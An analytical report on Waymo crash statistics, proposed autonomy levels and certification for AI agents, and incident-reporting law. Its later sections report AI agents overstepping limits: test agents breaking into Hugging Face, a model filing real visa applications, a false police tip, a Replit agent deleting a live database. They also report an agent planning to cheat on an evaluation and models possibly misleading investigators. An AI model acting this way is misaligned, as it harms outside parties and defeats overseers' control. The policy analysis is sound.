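The main difficulty was deciding which of Waymo's crashes to count. People seldom call the police about scraped bumpers, but Waymo had to report them to NHTSA. The researchers therefore read every crash description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. Two of the three had to agree, and they discussed the remaining cases.

Waymo's driverless cars had 372 reported crashes on public roads, or 7.4 per million miles. Teoh and colleagues judged that only 64 of these, including doubtful cases, were serious enough to report to the police. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68 per cent below the human rate of 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles (95 per cent confidence interval 60 to 75 per cent). Comparing all 372 crashes with the human rate would make Waymo look almost twice as dangerous as human drivers, but only because the human rate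 leaves out crashes that weren't reported to the police.

The result relies on the researchers' personal judgement about which minor incidents to dismiss. At the human rate, Waymo would have had 203 crashes, so the difference would disappear only if the researchers had wrongly dismissed 139 of the 308 minor incidents, or 45 per cent. The mix of cities does not explain the difference either. Weighting the human rates by where Waymo drove still gives a reduction of 67 per cent.

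Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, though this figure is based on only two crashes. Other drivers ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40 per cent less often than into human-driven cars, a difference that could be due to chance. This pattern also makes sense, because a careful robotaxi has more control over whether it hits the vehicle ahead than over whether it is hit from behind.

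Waymo has since published results for 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Loupia (2026) notes in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* that the company had never before expressed its record as crashes avoided. The crash numbers below are calculated from Waymo's rounded figures, and the ranges are approximate 95 per cent intervals that account only for chance variation in Waymo's own count.

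| Outcome | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

The largest reductions were at intersections, where Waymo had 15 injury crashes against an expected 404. It had 88 rear-end injury crashes against an expected 169. An earlier peer-reviewed paper by Waymo's researchers, covering 56.7 million miles, found a similar pattern, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026).

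More mileage has also resolved a concern about crashes with cyclists. In the IIHS study, Waymo's rate of these crashes was 19 per cent above the human rate, but this came from only three crashes, and the interval ran from 62 per cent below the human rate to 269 per cent above it. Waymo's larger record has 9 injury crashes with cyclists, where human drivers would have had about 65.

### How far to trust Waymo's figures

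Waymo has a commercial interest in these results, and it chose the methods. Outsiders can check the crashes because the company lists the NHTSA report number for each one. The mileage is harder to check, and Teoh and colleagues also took their mileage from Waymo. But the IIHS difference would disappear only if Waymo had driven less than a third of the miles it reported, which is hard to believe of a company that also reports its operations to California's regulators.

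The choice of human benchmark matters more. For San Francisco, Waymo assumes that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS figure is 1.27. Waymo's figure includes an estimate of unreported crashes and gives more weight to the busy streets where its cars drive most. The IIHS figure also covers Oakland and other surrounding areas. Waymo's choices are defensible, since its cars drive mainly in the dense parts of the city, but they greatly affect the result. Waymo's own injury rate of 0.67 is 90 per cent below its benchmark but only about 50 per cent below the IIHS one.

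Empty cars also make Waymo's injury figures look better, because they have no passengers to injure. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in the state carry no passenger. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in its car, and that airbag crashes fell by about as much as injury crashes. This answers the statistical objection well. Whether the streets become safer also depends on how much driving robotaxis add. At Waymo's crash rates, they would have to drive more than five miles for every human mile they replaced before the total number of injury crashes rose.

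The harshest criticism comes from a transport research programme at Hunter College in New York, which, according to Walford, found that Waymo's rate of crashes with serious injury or death was 1.5 times that of the city's taxi and ride-hailing drivers. Professional drivers are a reasonable comparison for a robotaxi, and a tougher one than the average motorist. But the finding is hard to reconcile with Waymo's count of three such crashes. If both were right, the city's taxi and ride-hailing drivers would have one serious or fatal crash about every 136 million miles, a lower rate than the national rate for road deaths alone.

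The two analyses probably classify crashes differently. Waymo counts a crash as serious only when a police report records a death or an incapacitating injury, and it labels a case unknown if it cannot get the report in time. That could make its count too low. Comparing cities can also mislead, because Waymo's benchmarks show human drivers in San Francisco having almost four times as many serious crashes per mile as those in Phoenix.

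There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than the average driver on the streets they use. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) quotes the institute's president calling them safer "on a limited scale". Outsiders can't calculate crash rates for companies that keep their mileage private. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to make companies report mileage by month, place and type of supervision, and to stop letting them withhold entire crash descriptions.

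### How many miles would settle the question of deaths

Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so a safe record needs far more miles behind it. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation worked out how many in 2016, using a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a car is exactly as deadly as that, its chance of driving *m* miles without a death is:

P(no deaths) = e^(−*rm*), where *r* = 1.09 / 100,000,000

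The chance falls to 5 per cent when *rm* equals the natural logarithm of 20, which is about 3.0:

*m* = 3.0 / *r* ≈ 275 million miles

Driving 275 million miles without a death would show, with 95 per cent confidence, that an automated car's death rate is below the human rate. If the human rate is one death per 80 million miles, 240 million miles would be enough.

Waymo's 271 million miles are close to the distance the formula requires, but that distance applies only if there are no deaths. In January 2025 a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. Waymo did not cause the crash, but the death counts in this comparison because the human figures also include drivers who were not at fault.

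The benchmark also needs adjusting, because the rate of 1.09 counts each death once, however many vehicles were involved, while Waymo's record includes every fatal crash involving one of its cars. Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. On that basis, Waymo needs about half the distance.

| Deaths or fatal crashes so far | Miles needed against 1.09 deaths per 100 million | Miles needed against 2.2 vehicles in fatal crashes per 100 million |
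|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 136 million |
| 1 | 435 million | 215 million |
| 2 | 578 million | 286 million |

With one fatal crash, Waymo's mileage would be enough by the second measure but not the first, and with two it would not be enough by either. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths. The fall in serious injuries makes a lower death rate likely, because many of the same crashes cause both. That fall is weaker evidence about unusual failures, such as a Cruise robotaxi dragging a pedestrian while pulling over.

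These miles also come from many versions of the software, all driven on surface streets in a few cities without much snow. They are not evidence about freeways or other companies. According to Walford, Aurora's driverless trucks had covered nearly 440,000 miles by June 2026, less than a six-hundredth of 275 million miles. A regulator that required proof about deaths before allowing driverless service would never get it, because only a large service can drive enough miles to provide it.

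### Harm without a crash

On 8 July 2026 NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to the industry about a "clear pattern" of driverless cars getting in the way of emergency crews. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke and traffic cones. According to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026), Morrison named no companies or incidents in the letter. Local media had reported that in late May a Waymo in Dallas partly blocked the route of fire engines going to a burning apartment building.

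If a stopped robotaxi delays an ambulance by four minutes and the patient dies, the crash database would miss it, because NHTSA's order defines a crash as a physical impact and the operator has nothing to report. Miles are also the wrong measure of exposure for such obstructions. A useful rate would divide the number of obstructions by the number of emergency scenes the cars encountered, but companies do not have to report either number.

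Such failures can affect many cars at once, unlike most human mistakes. Walford reports that a power cut in December 2025 stalled nearly 1,600 Waymo vehicles. A car that stops when its software can't handle a situation is unlikely to hit anybody, so caution that improves the crash figures can also block more traffic.

Waymo's failures to stop for school buses in Atlanta and Austin also did not appear in the crash counts. The company recalled its software in December 2025, and on 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the incidents happened after the date Waymo gave for completing the software update. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, so a crash rate counts the miles that included those illegal passes as safe.

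## Autonomy levels proposed for general-purpose AI agents

Since 2023, researchers and companies have proposed at least eight autonomy scales for AI agents. Most copy the numbered levels of the driving scale, but general-purpose agents have no single task like driving to divide up, so each scale grades something else.

### What each scale grades

The scale that later proposals borrow from most comes from Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. It grades the role that the agent's design leaves to the user:

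- At L1 the user is an operator, who plans and directs the work while the agent helps on request.
- At L2 the user is a collaborator. Both sides plan and do tasks, and the user can take over the agent's work at any point.
- At L3 the user is a consultant. The agent does most of the planning and work but asks for expertise and preferences. The user can request changes but may have no way to take over directly.
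- At L4 the user is an approver, whom the agent contacts only when it is stuck or needs consent for a consequential action.
- At L5 the user is an observer, who can read the activity log and press an emergency off switch but cannot otherwise intervene.

Feng and colleagues illustrate the levels with an agent asked to report on how generative AI has affected the US economy. At L2, the user might do the data analysis and leave the reading to the agent. At L4, the agent picks the datasets and asks the user only for something like a password. The model and tools are the same at every level, which is why Feng and colleagues call autonomy a design decision.

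The proposal distinguishes autonomy from agency, which depends on what the agent's tools let it do. An agent that has only a calculator but runs unattended all day has high autonomy and low agency. The "user" in the level definitions can also be another AI agent, so an L2 rating does not guarantee that a person is involved.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts the driving scale more directly. Its levels run from A.0, where the system can act only as its principal (the person or organisation it works for) dictates, to A.5, where it does everything without oversight. At A.2 it automates "a range of" tasks, and the principal must be ready to take control at any time. At A.3 it does most tasks alone but needs input on critical decisions. These definitions are harder to apply than SAE's because nobody has listed the tasks an agent might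 do, so it is unclear what counts as "the majority" of them.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate agents on autonomy, goal complexity, generality, and efficacy. Efficacy combines how much an agent can change its environment with whether that environment is simulated, mediated by people, or physical. An agent with limited power over physical objects gets the same efficacy score, E.3, as one with moderate power that works only through human intermediaries. An agent that deletes a company's live database fits none of these environments well, though this is one of the more obvious ways for a software agent to do damage.

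An older scale, proposed in 2023 by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, ranks AI systems by autonomy as tools, consultants, collaborators, experts and agents. Greater capability makes the higher levels possible, but designers may still choose a lower one. The terms this scale shares with Feng and colleagues' scale are easy to confuse, because "consultant" refers to the AI here and to the user there.

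Zheng and colleagues, most of whom work at an ExxonMobil technology company, rate capability and permission on separate scales. Capability runs from C1 (a model that returns a result when called) to C5 (a system that can run a whole operation). Permission runs from A1 to A5, and the levels are nicknamed for what the person does: hands on, instructions on, eyes on, mind on and mind off. Reviewers first rate the system's capability, which sets the highest permission level they may grant. If the risk at that level is unacceptable, they consider lower levels. If it is unacceptable even at A1, the developers have to redesign the system.

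They describe two agents in use. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could pursue that goal unsupervised (C4), but a bad repair could corrupt other data, so a person approves consequential actions (A3). The other helps engineers interpret about 20,000 oilfield reports a year. It can act (C3), but the company only lets it advise (A2), because nobody can take back wrongly sized equipment once it is down a well.

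The two papers disagree about simple systems. Feng and colleagues think a fairly weak agent can work alone if its task is simple and well defined. Zheng and colleagues' table caps a C1 system at A1, so a basic program could not run unattended. Their text, however, allows weaker systems more freedom within a narrow scope. This seems more sensible than the table, since companies have left simple programs running overnight for decades.

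Other proposals grade each kind of action instead of the whole agent. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* has five levels, from A0 (observe only) to A4 (may pass some of its authority to other agents). In *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, Zeltser (2026) recommends that security teams keep a table with one row per workflow, recording the autonomy level, who answers for it and when the grant expires. The expiry date is useful because someone then has to decide whether to renew the grant.

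*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) rejects the highest level of autonomy, arguing that people give up more control with each level and that the risks rise accordingly. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also consider full autonomy undesirable, unless the system is contained, robustly aligned with human aims and limited in what it can do.

### Grading a coding agent

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug in a software library that other companies use. The agent may edit files and run tests without asking but must ask before publishing the new version. The programmer can follow its progress and interrupt.

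This is L4 on Feng and colleagues' scale, because the agent needs the user only for a consequential step or when it gets stuck. It is A3 on Zheng and colleagues' permission scale. The programmer can undo the edits through version control, and the one action that is hard to undo needs consent.

Now the programmer changes one setting and lets the agent publish without asking.

| Setting | User's role (Feng and colleagues) | Permission (Zheng and colleagues) | Capability (Zheng and colleagues) |
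|---|---|---|---|
| Agent asks before publishing | L4, approver | A3, eyes on | C4 |
| Agent publishes without asking | Between L4 and L5 | A4, mind on | C4 |

The permission level rises to A4 because the agent can now take a consequential and possibly irreversible step without approval. Other companies may install a faulty version before anyone withdraws it. The user's role is harder to grade. L4 requires the agent to seek approval for consequential actions, which this agent no longer does for the most consequential one. But the programmer can still interrupt the agent and answer its questions, which L5 rules out.

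Changing the setting does not make publishing any more reversible. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) makes the general point that whether an action can be undone depends on the action, not on who authorised it. If the programmer had removed the publishing tool instead, the agent could have stayed at L4 and been much less dangerous. A user-role level therefore means little without a list of the agent's tools.

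Grading each kind of action separately gives the clearest answer here. On the scale in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, publishing moves from A2 (only after approval) to A3 (alone, within set limits), while editing and testing keep their levels. The drawback is that an agent with 50 kinds of action needs 50 grades.

### How much autonomy people give agents

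*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a study the AI company Anthropic published in February 2026, reports how often people let its coding agent, Claude Code, run without any manual approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20 per cent of them, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent.

Experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic thinks these users had moved from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in. That is plausible, but they may also have been attempting harder tasks, which need more correction.

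The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The increase was smooth across model releases, so better models probably don't fully explain it.

Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. About 73 per cent appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. Anthropic's own model, Claude, classified the actions and sometimes misidentified human involvement where there was none, so the 73 per cent figure is an upper limit. Involvement was lower for complex tasks (67 per cent) than for the simplest ones (87 per cent).

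Users who approve an action have not necessarily checked it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of permission requests. This does not prove carelessness, since most requests are for harmless commands that a careful person would also approve. But when Claude Code presented a whole plan for approval, users rejected 39 per cent. People seem to engage more with a question about what to do than with a long series of requests to run commands, which is an argument for consulting users instead of only asking for their approval.

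A controlled study gives better evidence about attention. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests, much as research on human vigilance predicts. Real users may do somewhat better, because they work on their own projects and have more to lose.

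An automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent). The check is a second program that reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. The testers caught six commands that it missed, so the two together would have stopped 943. Anthropic sells the product and designed the study, but the gap between the testers and the check is too wide to be explained by small design flaws. In August, Anthropic made the check the default for new sessions on most of its non-enterprise plans.

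The programmer Simon Willison accepts that the check is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that it still let through 11 per cent of the dangerous commands. He worries more about attackers who hide instructions in material the agent reads. In a test Anthropic commissioned from an outside company, none of 720 such attacks succeeded against its newest models with the check switched on.

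A programmer who switches on the automatic check moves from approver towards observer, which raises the agent's level on Feng and colleagues' scale even though the agent is now less likely to do serious damage. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* might leave the level unchanged, because its A2 level accepts either human approval or "equivalent external confirmation".

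Claude Code is one product, used mostly for programming. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, is broader. It catalogues 177,436 publicly available tools that agents can call. A language model sorted them into tools for perceiving (such as searching a database), reasoning, and acting (such as editing files or sending money). Between November 2024 and February 2026, the share of downloads that went to tools for acting rose from 27 to 65 per cent. Much of the growth came from general tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer.

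This evidence concerns agency rather than autonomy, because Stein notes that an agent's autonomy depends on how somebody configures it, not on its tools. The download figures cover only about a fifth of the tool packages, and they count installations, so a developer who tries a tool once counts as much as a company that runs it all day. Software tools account for 90 per cent of downloads, so the study provides little evidence about agents in hospitals or banks. It also cites a survey in which 68 per cent of organisations using agents typically let them take no more than ten steps before a person intervened. Many agents can now do more, but their operators still limit how much they do without human intervention.

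### Certificates for a level

Feng and colleagues suggest that an independent body could certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. The process would go as follows:

1. The developer applies, handing over a working copy of the agent for private testing and an "autonomy case", a document that argues with evidence that the agent operates at a given level and no higher.
2. The certifying body runs its own private tests. It could be a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a non-profit such as METR, which evaluates AI models, or a company.
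3. If the results match the autonomy case, the body issues a certificate for that level. Otherwise the developer has to revise the agent or the case.
4. The developer stores the certificate with the agent's other data, where people and other agents can read it.

A certificate would apply only to a particular combination of model, instructions, tools and working environment, and changing any of these could void it. For example, a new tool for altering a database would create new situations where the agent should ask for approval. The developer would then have to apply again, though the certifying body could handle minor updates quickly.

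Feng and colleagues propose determining an agent's level through an "assisted evaluation". The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and if it reaches a chosen success rate, it is at L5. If not, it tries again with someone who can give approvals (L4), then with someone who offers advice (L3), and so on. Its level depends on the least help it needs to reach that rate.

This procedure could rate a dangerous agent too low. An incompetent agent that never asks for help would fail the early rounds and be rated L2 or L1, even though in use it would act without consulting the user. Feng and colleagues also want testers to record how the user was involved. That might expose the problem, but the rating would then have to depend on when the agent asks for help as well as on whether it succeeds.

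A more practical difficulty is that users can change the default settings. Anthropic found that 25 per cent of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed. A certificate based on the default settings would not describe those sessions. The certifying body would have to test the most permissive setting available or require developers to lock the settings.

### Who pays when an agent does harm

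Autonomy levels could also help courts decide who is liable. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from the European think tank Interface, uses Britain's Automated Vehicles Act as its model. That law makes a company, rather than the person on board, responsible for how a self-driving car drives. The brief proposes five levels for AI agents, based on how broad their functions are, who decides when and how they act, and which outside systems they can reach. Users would carry most of the liability at the lower levels, and it would shift to developers at the higher levels, including those who built the underlying model and those who turned it into an agent.

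In the brief's summary, responsibility starts to shift at level 3, but in the main text the user is still responsible at that level. The brief also describes British law as based on levels, although the Act has a single threshold. The law is therefore a better precedent for moving liability at one clear point than for shifting it gradually.

A larger difference is that British officials must authorise a car as self-driving before anyone may use it that way. Nobody authorises AI agents like this, so users have no official assurance that an agent is safe. Interface concludes that users should keep some responsibility even at level 5, because they might otherwise deploy a reckless agent, believing that somebody else would pay.

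Interface hopes that developers would add approval steps to reduce their liability, but the Claude Code study shows the risk in that. If requesting approval keeps an agent at level 3, a developer can shift liability to users by asking them to approve everything, even though most will miss the one request that matters. Interface partly anticipates this, since it wants developers to build in safeguards for when human oversight falls short. A court would do better to ask whether the user had a realistic chance of preventing the harm than which level the agent was at.

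Rossini (2026) wrote in December, in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, that important gaps remain in liability for agents, especially the liability of the companies that develop the models.

### What regulators do now

No regulator appears to make approval of a general-purpose agent depend on its autonomy level. The legal duties attached to an agent under the EU's AI Act depend on what people use it for and where, according to the law firm Steptoe in *AI Agents Navigating Emerging Risks and Compliance Challenges Under EU Law*. An agent that sorts job applications could be subject to strict rules even if a person approves every step. In February 2026, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, proposed classifying agents partly by autonomy level, as *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) reports, but the proposal is not binding.

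China has come closest. On 8 May 2026, according to AI Agent Store's *Weekly signal* (2026), three government bodies issued a policy on agents that includes registration in sensitive sectors. Forkast, a news site, reports that developers must sort an agent's decisions into those only the user may make, those that need the user's authorisation and those the agent may make alone. The categories apply to individual decisions rather than whole agents, so the coding agent could edit files alone but need authorisation to publish. Because developers do the sorting, two companies could easily put publishing in different categories.

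## Incident reporting for AI agents

Governments mostly do not approve general-purpose AI agents before people use them, so they depend on later reports to learn what the agents do wrong. Several laws now require such reports, mainly for events that kill or injure people or cause great damage, but the best-known agent incidents of 2026 did neither. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, notes that the public heard of these incidents only from independent researchers, government evaluators, the AI companies and the companies their agents broke into.

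### Who must report what

California passed the first of the American state laws, SB 53, in 2025. It lets AI companies design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose evidence about the risks, which lawmakers can use when writing later laws (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, *Trust but Verify*, 2026). New York and Illinois have since adopted similar laws.

| Rules | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | What the public sees |
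|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (since January 2026) | Death or injury from a loss of control or from tampering with or theft of a model; harm from a "catastrophic risk"; or a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger | State Office of Emergency Services | Anonymised yearly summaries, from 2027 |
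| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | A "critical safety incident", much as in California | 72 hours | DIGIT, a new state office | Companies' safety frameworks, not their incident reports |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights law; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay" under the Act, 2 to 15 days under the code | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No duty to publish reports |
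| US federal practices (October 2026, voluntary) | A control incident or near miss | None that binds | NIST, NSA and CISA | Whatever companies choose to share |

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect in January 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. An auditor could find incidents that a company failed to report.

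California's SB 53 counts a risk as "catastrophic" only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models has lower thresholds and gives companies two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. These deadlines apply only to companies that signed the code, but the reporting duty in the EU's AI Act covers every provider of a model that the EU classes as a systemic risk.

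### Control incidents and near misses

The federal practices are the only ones in the table that start from what the agent did instead of the harm that followed. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) set them out in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which uses the administration's term "super intelligence" for advanced AI.

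It defines a control incident as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that breach limits their operator set, either to define the task or to keep people in charge. The limits may be explicit or implicit, and an event can count even if it affects nobody outside the company.

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an incident that Anthropic disclosed in October. The company was testing a model on a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said the model had not compromised its systems.

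No one had hacked anything, so this was not a conventional cybersecurity incident, which US law defines as an event that jeopardises information or a computer system without lawful authority, or that breaks security rules. NIST, NSA and CISA distinguish cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system is the target, from control incidents, in which an AI system is the source. One event can be both, for example if an agent breaks into another company's network without instructions. But an agent can also cause a control incident without breaking into anything, for example by making an unauthorised payment or moving a machine it should have left alone.

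If an agent follows instructions that an attacker hid in a web page, the agencies count its actions as instructed, and therefore not primarily as a control incident. The distinction is sensible because the remedies differ, but investigators can apply it only if they know what the agent had read.

A control near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. In aviation and surgery, by contrast, whether an event counts as a near miss depends on whether it caused harm. An agent that escapes from a test without doing any damage has still caused a control incident. If the last working barrier stops the escape, the event is a near miss.

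The document also lists ten practices, from limiting what agents can reach to notifying the government. They include preparing ways to shut agents down quickly and setting up a channel for affected outsiders to report problems. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) calls the document the government's most detailed guidance on securing AI test environments, but the guidance is only advisory. The White House's Super Intelligence Force has said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, though its statement does not have the force of law. In October it put a senior defence official in charge of designing the process.

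### Two cases from 2026

*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) describes a security test that OpenAI ran in the summer of 2026 without enough safeguards to contain its models. The agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts shared AI models and data.

California officials said the breach fell below the state's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). This is unsurprising given the wording of SB 53, under which loss of control is reportable only if somebody dies or is hurt. A cyberattack by an unsupervised model can count as a catastrophic risk, but only if the harm is on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The clause on deception would apply only if the agents had deceived OpenAI and made a catastrophe materially more likely.

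State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom was wrong to veto Wiener's broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024. That bill would have required reports of incidents that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, including a model acting without a user's request. It might have covered the Hugging Face breach, though OpenAI could have disputed whether the breach raised that risk.

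OpenAI did notify the EU. The code's category for serious cybersecurity breaches includes cyberattacks, so it fits the case much better than anything in California's law. But GovAI notes that the EU rules do not require an independent investigation or require developers to routinely share the lessons with their competitors. The voluntary investigations that followed the breach produced some concrete lessons but left important questions unanswered.

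The breach was clearly a control incident under the federal definition, because the operator's limits include the intended scope of the task and Hugging Face was outside it. The word "uninstructed" could cause confusion, since an agent in a hacking test is instructed to break into something.

In the other case, which involved no hacking, an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false homicide tip in July. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. Hoefer reports that the police criticised the delay of roughly two months.

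The false tip would not have triggered California's law either, unless somebody had been hurt. It probably would not have met the EU's definition, although a false accusation could in principle lead to a wrongful arrest, and that might count as a breach of fundamental rights. It fits the federal definition well, because NIST, NSA and CISA list unauthorised communication with outsiders as an example.

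Anthropic might have met California's 15-day deadline even if the law had covered the tip, because the deadline runs from when a company discovers an incident, and Anthropic seems to have told the police within about two weeks. The much longer delay came before discovery. A deadline that starts at discovery gives companies no reason to look harder, and a company that monitors its agents poorly may never have to report anything. Reports should therefore give the dates of both the incident and its discovery, so that regulators can see how long each company takes to notice.

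Companies probably miss many incidents. Johnson writes that many of their own researchers think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes from test environments may have happened over the summer. Such a wide range shows that nobody has a reliable count. Chris Painter, president of the evaluation group METR, told Congress in October that companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models during tests, because there is too much data for people to read. The federal guidance warns against relying on AI monitors alone.

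### What an agent report should hold

In July 2025 a coding agent on Replit, a programming platform, reportedly deleted a company's live database during a freeze on changes, despite repeated instructions not to change anything. A regulator given only this description could record the damage but would not know what to fix.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes looking for three kinds of cause behind an incident. System factors come from how developers built the agent, such as its training or the software that connects the model to its tools. Contextual factors come from the situation, such as an unclear request or more access than the task needed. Cognitive errors are the agent's visible failures to notice something, understand it, choose a suitable action or carry it out properly. The paper uses the term "cognitive error" only to classify behaviour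 and does not assume that agents think as people do.

In the database case, the agent may have missed the freeze instruction, assumed it didn't cover the database, or understood it and issued the delete command anyway. Clearer instructions might help with the first two, but only a control outside the model would reliably stop the third. Removing the agent's ability to delete live data would have prevented the deletion in all three cases.

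To distinguish between such causes, investigators need information that only the developer or the company using the agent is likely to have. Ezell and colleagues separate what should go in every report from what companies should keep in case somebody investigates.

| Information | In the report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Relevant parts that are not sensitive, or a redacted copy | Everything that went into and came out of each component, including the model's written reasoning, with times and session identifiers |
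| System | Exact model and system version, and settings needed to repeat the run | Training methods, records of changes, safety measures and secure access to the same version |
| Tools | Names and versions, what they let the agent do and what access they require | Each action the agent attempted, what the tool returned, any errors and how the agent got access |

Investigators can lose this evidence quickly. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept users' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to keep nothing for some approved customers. If a customer's agent had sent the false police tip under the 30-day rule, its logs could have been deleted weeks before anyone noticed. Anthropic may well keep records of its own tests for longer. Ezell and colleagues recommend longer storage where agents handle money or use people's accounts, even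 if nothing has gone wrong.

A model's written reasoning can help investigators because it sometimes reveals a bad plan. In one evaluation, an OpenAI agent wrote down how it would cheat before doing so. But Ezell and colleagues caution that this text does not always reflect how the model reached its decision. Matias and Zhang argue that reinforcement learning can give models an incentive to mislead investigators, and that there is not yet a reliable way to minimise this problem. A record of the agent's actions is therefore better evidence than its explanation of them.

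### What the public databases can show

Public databases hold very little information about what tools an AI agent had or what it did with them. The AI Incident Database relies largely on press articles and has optional labels for the type of harm and the system's autonomy. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor also works from news stories, and sorts incidents and hazards by features such as severity, country and who was affected. Both are useful for following which problems reach the news, but neither systematically records agents' tools and actions.

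*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer catalogue that covers agents specifically. The team searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and the press. They found 602 candidates and merged the duplicates, which left 487 records disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026. Each record needs a source that the team could retrieve and a quotation from it that supports the claim. One person assigned or settled the labels, and a second checked every record but could see those labels, so the check does not measure how often two people would agree independently.

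The registry separates actual harm from flaws that have only been demonstrated. In 2025, for instance, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal private data. Kumar and colleagues count this as a demonstration because nobody documented harm to a customer.

Of the 336 records in which a generative AI agent took the action, 81 (24 per cent) involved real harm. The share rises with autonomy, from 8 per cent for assistants to 54 per cent for fully autonomous agents. The table, calculated from the registry's detailed counts, shows why this is weak evidence that autonomy causes harm.

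| Autonomy shown in the event | All records with harm | Attacks and failures in use | Flaws disclosed or demonstrated by researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 7 of 83 (8%) | 6 of 7 | 1 of 76 |
| Needs approval for consequential steps | 2 of 25 (8%) | 2 of 2 | 0 of 23 |
| Semi-autonomous | 40 of 169 (24%) | 40 of 52 | 0 of 117 |
| Fully autonomous | 32 of 59 (54%) | 30 of 33 | 2 of 26 |

At every autonomy level, most attacks and failures in real use caused harm, while almost none of the flaws found by researchers did. Fully autonomous agents have a higher share of harmful records mainly because 56 per cent of their records come from real use, compared with 8 per cent for assistants. Researchers may just have spent more time probing assistants. The registry has only two records of an approval-gated agent failing or being attacked in real use. This could mean that approval works, that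 few people used such agents, or that nobody reports failures that a person caught. The registry cannot show which explanation is right because it does not record how many tasks agents completed without trouble.

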